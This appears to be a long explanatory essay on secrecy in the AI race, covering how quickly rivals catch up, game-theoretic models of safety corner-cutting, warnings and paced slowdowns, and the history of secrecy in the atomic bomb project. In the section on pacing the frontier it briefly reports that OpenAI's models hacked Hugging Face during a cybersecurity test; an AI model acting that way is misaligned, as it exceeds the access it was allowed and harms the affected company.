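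According to the paper, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. At those rates, a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 22 months to match the leader's present performance. This is a rough estimate, because language models may improve at a different rate and followers' budgets also grow. But the measured lags are much shorter, which suggests that followers gain a good deal from distillation, copying or their own ingenuity.

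R1 was an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses, very speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. Even so, Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for such a difference. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those who publish. Even a follower that learned a method on the day of a release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

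### Secrets that may last

Even so, the leading labs probably do keep some secrets. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If the leaders' methods had leaked in full, the two companies could skip many of those experiments.

Other labs also lack a record of what failed. A frontier lab spends most of its computing power on experiments, many of which presumably show that an idea does not work. Nobody can recover those results by questioning the finished model. DeepSeek published two of its failures, which saved other labs some trouble, but a closed lab has no commercial reason to do the same.

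Know-how can also be hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had personal contact with someone who had already built one. Training a large model may need similar experience, such as knowing which early warning signs matter in a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Hiring one person from a rival may not bring all of that experience, because it is spread across several people.

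Large gains can also come from many small ones. Fifty tricks that each made training 3% more efficient would together make it more than four times as efficient, if their effects multiplied. A researcher who left the lab might know only a few of them. Some methods also improve efficiency more at larger scale, so a small lab that learned one would benefit less than the larger lab that developed it.

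The size of these hidden advantages is hard to estimate because outsiders know least about the best-kept secrets. These advantages may matter more as labs keep their strongest models for internal use, since rivals need access to a model to distil it. Epoch AI also expects frontier labs to gain more from using their own AI for research over the next few years, which could widen their lead even if rivals' share of computing power stayed the same.

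## Does secrecy make the race safer or more dangerous?

Secrecy can put one lab far enough ahead to slow down for safety. It can also keep warnings from people who could act on them and make it hard for rivals to trust each other's promises. Which effect matters more depends on what the labs keep secret and how the race works.

### A lead that leaves room for safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom knew of no academic work on the question when he wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected that if labs promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas, AI would advance somewhat faster, because labs would duplicate less of each other's work. A law that forced companies to publish might slow progress instead, since they would earn less from new ideas. He thought openness would affect the race itself more than the speed of progress. If every lab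 had the same algorithms, only computing power and data would separate them, so more labs would be near the front when someone was about to build superintelligence.

In a close race, the leader loses the chance to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is working. A lab with a year's lead can do this work and still finish first, but a lab with a month's lead can't. If many others are just behind it, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguard. The same problem arises if a safe system is slower or less capable than an unsafe one. The best closed models are now about three to seven months ahead of the best open ones, so a six-month pause could use up the whole lead, though the labs' internal models may be further ahead.

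Openness makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI and keep the benefits. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, when he said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Bostrom found an exception, which comes from how a group's size affects its chances of winning. In a closed race each group has to make every discovery itself, so a group twice as large is more than twice as likely to win. In an open race everyone shares the existing ideas and the winner may need to add only one last insight, so a group's chances are roughly proportional to its size.

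Suppose a lab of 100 people competes with 100 people who each work alone. If each competitor's chance of winning is proportional to its size, someone working alone wins half the time. If it is proportional to the square of its size, the lab wins 99% of the time. Openness could therefore help a small group to take control, but only if computers were already powerful enough and just the idea was missing. That seems unlikely today, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power. When computing power is the bottleneck, openness instead favours governments and rich companies, which can buy the most of it.

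Bostrom took seriously the argument that outsiders make AI safer. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, so outside criticism may help safety more than capability. He was less convinced that many AI systems built by different labs would keep each other in check. If the labs all copy the same open design, their systems may all have the same flaw.

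His conclusions differ for each kind of openness:

- **Safety techniques:** labs should share them, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else.
- **Goals and governance:** openness is generally welcome, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to hurry.
- **Capabilities:** openness helps governments and the public prepare, but it may intensify the race.
- **Science and code:** openness does little harm early on, when the ideas would spread anyway, and is most dangerous near the end.

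A lab could publish at first and stop later, so its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the final product. OpenAI has since followed roughly this course.

These conclusions also depend on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want superintelligence sooner if it would lengthen lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe. Bostrom thought that person had a strong reason against late openness about methods, because the leader would lose its chance to pause.

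### Cutting corners to win

Labs can also keep secret how far they have got, as distinct from how they got there. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this kind of secrecy. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities matter for each team:

- *c* is its capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
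- *s* is the level of safety it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is its enmity towards the other teams, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own choice.

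Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and suppose first that neither knows any capability, even its own. Both then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es* more than losing, so the gain is ε*es*/μ. The cost is the extra chance of a disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Gain and cost are equal when

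*s* = μ/(*en*)

or the team chooses *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here it gives 2/2 = 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team has less to lose by taking risks, because it would probably not win otherwise. Balancing gain and cost as before gives *es*(*n* − 1) = *c*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which the chosen safety rises with capability. The solution is

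*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. For these two teams, *s* = *c*/2.

This answer is easy to check. A rival with capability *y* chooses *y*/2, so its score is also *y*/2. The first team beats it if *y* is less than 2(*c* − *s*), which happens with probability *c* − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s*(*c* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *c*/2. The more capable team always wins, and the winner's capability has probability density *c*/2 between 0 and 2. The risk of disaster is therefore

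∫₀² (1 − *c*/2)(*c*/2) d*c* = 1/3

Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. Only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, now matters. The second team could overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's, and would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its own safety until these are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is bigger than *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can afford a safety level of only 0.3. The gap has probability density 1 − Δ/2, so the risk is

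∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(1 − Δ/2) dΔ = 5/12

Each increase in information has made this race more dangerous. The table shows this case and three others, calculated with the same formulas.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Capability range (μ) | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
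| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity nearly halves the risk in the second row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. Merging would also leave fewer teams, which usually reduces the risk. It can fail to do so when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be a weak team that took risks.

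The third row shows that secrecy about capabilities doesn't always help, even in this model. When teams know only their own capabilities, the danger comes from weak winners, which are common when μ is small; when capabilities are public, it comes from close races. With low enmity, the leading team needs only a small gap to feel safe, so making capabilities public is less dangerous than keeping them secret.

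The zeros are also less reassuring than they look. In the first row μ exactly equals *en*, and the risk would be 10% if μ fell from 2 to 1.8. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the case of complete ignorance was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would work. That case fits much less well now that labs constantly test their models and compare the scores. The practical choice today is between private and public information, and Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't show that either is safer in general.

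### When a small lead settles little

In the 2013 model a team with even the slightest advantage is certain to win. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dropped this assumption. They kept the same basic set-up for two teams but made the result partly a matter of luck. If *k* is a team's capability minus its safety level, the first team wins with probability

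exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 model.

Publishing capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on how close the teams turn out to be. Teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead, while those that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has little to fear.

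The balance between these effects depends on *m*. As luck becomes more important, a team gains less by cutting corners. If capabilities are public, all but the closest rivals become much more careful. If they are private, neither team learns when its rival has almost no chance of winning, so both keep taking risks. In a simulation with fairly hostile teams (*e* = 0.9, μ = 1.44), public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above 6. Complete ignorance was still at least as safe as either.

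It is hard to say which value of *m* fits AI. Emery and colleagues suggest that a race is more decisive if progress comes mainly from using more computing power with known algorithms, and less decisive if nobody knows which algorithms will lead to advanced AI. Both conditions are partly true of the present race. The order of the leading labs changes every few weeks, so a small lead evidently doesn't decide much yet. That could change if AI did most AI research and the leader's advantage began to compound.

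Emery and colleagues also considered a race in which the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, and found that this made the race more dangerous whatever the teams knew. Losers tend to be weaker teams, which cut more corners, and each team is tempted to leave some of the safety work to the other. This kind of race seems more realistic than one in which only the winner's AI is dangerous, since several labs already have models that can find and exploit security flaws.

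### Warnings that speed up a rival

A lab that discovers something dangerous about its model may have to choose between secrecy and a public warning. Anthropic faced this choice before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Ding (2026) uses that announcement to introduce a model of the problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. A warning lets defenders repair the weaknesses the AI could exploit. But a dangerous model is probably also an advanced one, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

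Suppose that 70% of the labs with proof of such a danger are technically advanced (*q* = 0.7). A rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab issuing the warning is advanced (*u* = 0.5). If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 (*K*ₕ) and a less advanced lab loses 1 (*K*ₗ), because the advanced lab's lead is more valuable. A warning brings either lab a benefit of 1.1 (*b*), minus the effort of preparing it, which varies at random.

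If the rival never responded, both kinds of lab would issue warnings equally often. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would want to respond after all. If it always responded, an advanced lab would never issue a warning, because 1.1 − 2 is negative, and the rival would have no reason to chase the labs that did. In equilibrium it responds some of the time. Ding's formula first gives the benefit at which the rival would respond to every warning:

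*b*† = *K*ₕ + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*ₕ − *K*ₗ)/(*q* − *u*) = 2 + (0.3 × 0.5 × 1)/0.2 = 2.75

The actual benefit is 1.1, so the rival responds with probability 1.1/2.75 = 0.4.

At that rate, an advanced lab issues a warning only if the cost of preparing it is below 1.1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.3, while the limit for a less advanced lab is 1.1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Advanced labs are more common but warn less often, so exactly half of the warnings come from them (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7), and the rival does equally well whether or not it responds. Most worryingly, advanced labs warn less than half as often as the others when given the same evidence of danger.

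Paying labs to publish warnings would produce more of them but also provoke rivals more often. If a subsidy doubled the benefit to 2.2, the rival would respond 80% of the time. An outsider looking only at the published warnings could miss this, because half of them would still come from advanced labs.

Ding finds that unsubsidised warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident. In this part of the model, the lab benefits from a warning only through a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. It would therefore pay for a warning that makes its rival speed up only if the repairs removed more risk than the rival's haste added. The argument fails if the lab has other reasons to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If the lab published partly for publicity, its decision is weaker evidence that the warning made people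 safer.

A confidential channel to defenders can avoid much of the problem, because it hides the news from the rival but not from the people who can repair the damage. In one of Ding's numerical examples, the chance that a public warning would provoke the rival fell from 61% to 8% when such a channel was added alongside public warnings. The channel also made the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even though each confidential report did less to prevent accidents than a public one.

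### The calls to pace the frontier

Labs could also agree to slow down together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the debate became more alarmed after OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

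On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He expected progress to "still seem fast". A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* (2026).

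Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear at the time how far the companies would go. In November he followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, so pacing has not meant halting new models.

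Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government limits could mainly protect the companies already ahead. Another difficulty is that each lab may expect its rivals to keep going if it slows down.

### Hidden models and broken promises

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these calls as the starting point for an economic model of when rivals would slow down without being forced to. In the model, two firms can each choose a speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

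As a simple case, suppose *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, and the risk per unit of time is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1. If both keep level with safety research, their profits grow at half that rate but there is no risk. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, so both firms do better by racing if the risk per unit of time is below 0.5. The general cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β).

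Above a risk of 0.5, both firms would do better if they slowed down together, and they can sustain this if each expects the other to respond to racing by racing immediately. But they can also get stuck in a race, because a firm that slows down alone only loses its lead. Racing remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches the level where (1 − *g*)α = 1. Above that level, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

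Those results assume that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's new capabilities stay internal for a fixed time before release, and that its rival can't see them until then. Under this assumption, a firm can promise to slow down but keep racing in secret, building up a lead before its rival notices.

With the same numbers and a risk of 0.75, keeping the promise is worth 0.40 to each firm if the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Breaking it is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and starts racing too, but 0.44 if the rival never notices. The two choices are equally good if the rival takes about 0.27 units of time to notice. With any longer delay, each firm would gain by cheating, so the agreement would collapse. The units are arbitrary, so this delay can't be converted into months.

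In general, if the risk is low, firms will not slow down together, however quickly they can detect cheating. If the risk is moderate, mutual slowing can last only if cheating is detected quickly. If the risk is high enough, mutual slowing can survive any delay in detection, because a firm that raced in secret would endanger itself. Even then, the firms may still race if they expect each other to.

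The model is an argument for openness about internal capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing progress before release, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. METR's October review of Anthropic shows that some such access is already possible. This access would deter cheating only if rivals soon learned enough about the results to respond, but the lab wouldn't have to publish its training methods.

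The model has only two firms, however, and they care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, slowing down would be easier to sustain. More competitors would probably make it harder, because someone would have to watch them all. The developers of the best open-weight models are only a few months behind, so an agreement between two American labs would give those developers a chance to catch up.

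### Openness as a weapon

The race models leave out how years of secrecy affect the people and institutions that practise it. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz discussed these effects in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He argued that a country which keeps its technology secret may gain at first but will eventually fall behind a more open one, so openness strengthens a society even against secretive rivals. He used "openness" to mean "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions".

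Kantrowitz first argued that secrecy makes some mistakes harder to correct. Anyone can correct an ordinary error, but some errors are "cherished" because powerful people would be embarrassed or lose money if they admitted them. In open science, critics can attack such errors at conferences and in journals. People inside a secret project can't call on outside experts, so the dispute becomes a political struggle that the more powerful side tends to win. This matters most for ambitious projects, which are likely to make several false starts.

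Second, he argued that secrecy encourages corruption. Officials who don't have to justify their decisions in public can tolerate waste and delay, or protect their own budgets. He thought the damage builds up because secrecy protects the officials who should stop it.

Kantrowitz used an official argument for secrecy as evidence. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on codes because a handful of mathematicians might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected even the best secret programmes abroad to miss things that a small open group would find. He asked whether the NSA might be missing such things too.

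Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. An open society that suddenly closes its research in a war keeps its good habits for a while, and he thought the Manhattan Project had benefited from this. On this view, the frontier labs may still be benefiting from the open research culture they came from, since most of them became secretive only in the past few years.

The essay gives few examples, and some examples point the other way. Private companies usually develop products in secret and do not seem to decay as a result. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking codes, years before academics published it. Military research agencies and their contractors have worked in secret for decades without an obvious decline, though nobody knows how well they would have done in the open.

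These examples are mostly evidence against the claim that the damage keeps growing. If secrecy instead does steady harm, a country might reasonably accept that harm for as long as the advantage outweighs it. Another objection is that a country can give information first to the people most likely to use it well, as with Ding's confidential channel, rather than telling everyone or no one.

### Why the models disagree

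Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals can react when a team speeds up. In the models of Armstrong and Emery and their colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut corners or give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep changing speed, so each can respond if the other accelerates, and that threat can deter both from accelerating. This fits the present race better, because the labs release new models every few months. The assumption of a single choice would fit better if one lab could gain a decisive lead before anyone else noticed.

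The models also differ on how much a small lead is worth. If the slightest lead wins everything, publishing capabilities is dangerous because it shows close rivals how little separates them. If luck also matters, publishing can help by showing others that they have no need to hurry.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of secrets. Bostrom worried mainly that published methods let followers catch up. The formal models concern information about capability or danger, which can be shared without revealing how to build anything. A lab could therefore keep its methods secret to protect its lead and still let outsiders check its internal capabilities.

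Ding's reassuring result about voluntary warnings also depends on the assumption that the lab itself would suffer in a disaster. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down because a disaster would end their profits. If a lab expected other people to bear most of the harm, it would have less reason to warn them or slow down.

Finally, Kantrowitz assumed that secrecy gradually makes an organisation worse at its work, while the race models don't include this effect. If general AI is only a few years away, most of the decline he predicted would come too late to affect who builds it first.

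## What did secrecy achieve in the atomic bomb project?

Secrecy hid most of the American bomb project from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, whose spies were reading British reports by the autumn of 1941. It probably delayed the first Soviet bomb by less than defenders of secrecy hoped. It also slowed the American work at times and made it harder for people inside the project to judge whether they were still in a race.

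### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction would grow very fast. Szilard applied for a British patent in June 1934 and asked the government to keep it secret under a 1907 law that allowed this for weapons. The patent office did not publish it until 1949.

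There was little to hide in Szilard's patent. Alex Wellerstein goes through it on his blog Restricted Data and finds that it describes neither a bomb nor a working reactor. In Szilard's main example, carbon and beryllium atoms pass neutrons back and forth, so each reaction starts only one more and the process never grows. Szilard also suggested that some element might release extra neutrons, but he didn't know which.

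MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the researcher Katja Grace studied Szilard to check the popular story that he foresaw nuclear weapons years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. He hoped it would interest the British military, but it didn't. The patent's main benefit was that Szilard had already spent five years on the problem when the news of fission arrived.

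### The failed silence of 1939

That news reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep any work on chain reactions quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and prepare for it.

In February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he would send a cable if American physicists agreed on secrecy. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French physicists assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

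Szilard and his friends then proposed a more careful plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted the plan would work. Fermi disliked it but accepted the majority's decision.

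Joliot-Curie refused in April. He believed in open science, and his team feared that someone else would publish first, making it harder for them to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Finally, they had seen a news report that wrongly suggested Americans had already published the same discovery.

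A second misunderstanding influenced Columbia's decision to publish. According to Szilard's recollections, he had told a physicist in Illinois about the group's results in confidence. A colleague learned that the physicist knew and concluded that the secret was out. George Pegram, who had to settle the question, decided that Columbia should publish too.

The French soon published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous, but the plan could probably have caused only a short delay. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that after hearing about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought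 of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

### Voluntary censorship in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans mostly kept publishing. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

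Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just found a way to organise the secrecy Szilard wanted. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. When the withheld papers eventually appeared, their authors would get credit for the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled nearly everything Americans published on fission, without government help. By then German troops had overrun France, and physicists who would have refused six months earlier now agreed to the arrangement.

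Szilard had already persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a May 1940 paper. In it, Turner predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission, which is how the United States later made plutonium for bombs. According to Ord, German physicists had the same idea by July, but the Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Withholding the paper therefore gained about two months on Germany and nearly three years on the Soviet Union.

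### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite might work. Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram persuaded him to keep it secret.

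In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption. Germany gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough. Weart concluded that if Fermi's figure had appeared in print, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes that much less likely. Park and colleagues went back to the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment on a computer. Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, here in millibarns. Fermi's figure for carbon was 3.0, Bothe's was 7.5, and the modern simulation gives 3.15. Fermi was nearly right, but Park and colleagues think this was luck, since his experiment had errors of its own and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

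Bothe's graphite did absorb too many neutrons, because it contained boron. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 parts per million for the graphite American manufacturers made specially for the first reactor. The Germans discovered the boron within months. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but judged making purer carbon "practically impossible".

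The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too. They succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke.

The question isn't fully settled. After the war, a Siemens manager claimed that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, though Park and colleagues suspect he meant a heat treatment that does not remove boron. Fermi's figure would probably have made the Germans suspect their samples sooner. But according to Ord, Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. There is little evidence that keeping Fermi's figure secret was decisive.

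### What Flerov noticed

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wanted his country to resume nuclear research, which had stopped when Germany invaded in 1941. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one. Ord says the Soviets noticed the missing papers in 1940, but Flerov's letter is from 1942.

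Flerov's reasoning is well documented, but its effect on Stalin is less certain. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, the letter alone probably would not have made a difference. Soviet intelligence already had much better information from the MAUD Report, in which a British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The spy John Cairncross passed on the committee's findings that autumn.

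At first nothing happened. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway said that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Soviet intelligence, thought the material might be a trap because it was too good. German troops were also approaching Moscow, and a bomb that would take years to build could not stop them. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after reports of German work had also arrived, so the empty journals were at most one of several warnings.

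### Compartmentalisation

Secrecy was already slowing the American work before the Army took over. The British sent the MAUD Report to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, and he filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied and told leading American scientists about the findings himself. The Americans had missed the importance of fast neutrons until the British explained it. With slow neutrons, a bomb would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. Wellerstein considers the British report, not Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, the turning point in the American effort.

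When General Leslie Groves took command, he made compartmentalisation the rule. This limited what any one spy could steal, and Groves also thought it kept people focused on their work. It suited the huge factories, where a worker could watch a dial without knowing what the plant produced.

Oppenheimer argued that compartmentalization would not suit Los Alamos, where physicists, chemists and explosives experts had to solve one another's problems. He held a weekly meeting at which scientists with clearance could hear about difficulties across the whole laboratory. Groves accepted this reluctantly. In return, the scientists worked at a remote site guarded by the Army, and censors read their mail.

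The physicist Richard Feynman later described how the stricter rule could endanger workers and slow their work. Workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water slows neutrons and so greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. This could have led to a deadly accident. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to the people in charge so that they could redesign the plant. Feynman also ran a group of young soldiers who did calculations at Los Alamos without knowing their purpose. He recalled that after he got permission to tell them, they completed nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. They had also found better ways to organise the work, but Feynman thought they had looked for them because they now knew why it mattered.

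Szilard claimed after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months. There is no way to test this estimate, and it may have been biased because he and Groves detested each other.

Oppenheimer's openness also made spying easier. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944, was spying for the Soviet Union and could learn about far more than his own calculations. But stricter rules did not keep spies out. George Koval gathered information as a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, and David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the explosive parts he worked on.

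### Espionage and the Soviet bomb

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, noted in 1944 that the latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Another Soviet source put the total after the war at 10,000 pages. Most of the spies acted out of conviction, and many were offended by offers of money.

Some of the stolen information corrected serious mistakes. Soviet physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, which would not work with natural uranium. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. They then almost immediately worked out the right layout, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator. They also learned that such a reactor would make plutonium. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

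Groves himself released much more in the Smyth Report, published on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. He expected scientists to talk once they went home, so he commissioned a public account of what they could safely discuss, which gave him a clear basis for prosecuting anyone who disclosed more. The report described how to enrich uranium and make plutonium but left out implosion, the method of detonating the plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. The first printing also included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stall a reactor. The government removed the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the deletion showed them that the problem was important.

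The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb worked. Stalin immediately turned a project of perhaps a thousand people into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949.

According to Ord, historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in 1943 rather than, perhaps, in August 1945. Holloway agrees that the Soviets would have gone more slowly without spies, but stresses that they had strong physicists who could use the information. They also had to check all of it, because they couldn't be sure Fuchs was reliable.

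The estimates are uncertain because the Soviet project lacked uranium as well as information. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. According to Kurchatov, a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Groves had tried to buy up the world's supply and believed that the West controlled about 90% of it, but Soviet prospectors found more. If uranium was the main bottleneck, knowing the design earlier may have saved less time than it seems.

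Soviet scientists got almost no useful help from spies in designing the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs reported on early American ideas, but these were misleading. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the first American one. Matching the first American atomic bomb had taken it four years, even with thousands of stolen pages. By the 1950s it had factories and experienced staff, so comparing the two projects can't measure the value of espionage, but it suggests that secrecy alone would not have preserved the American monopoly for long.

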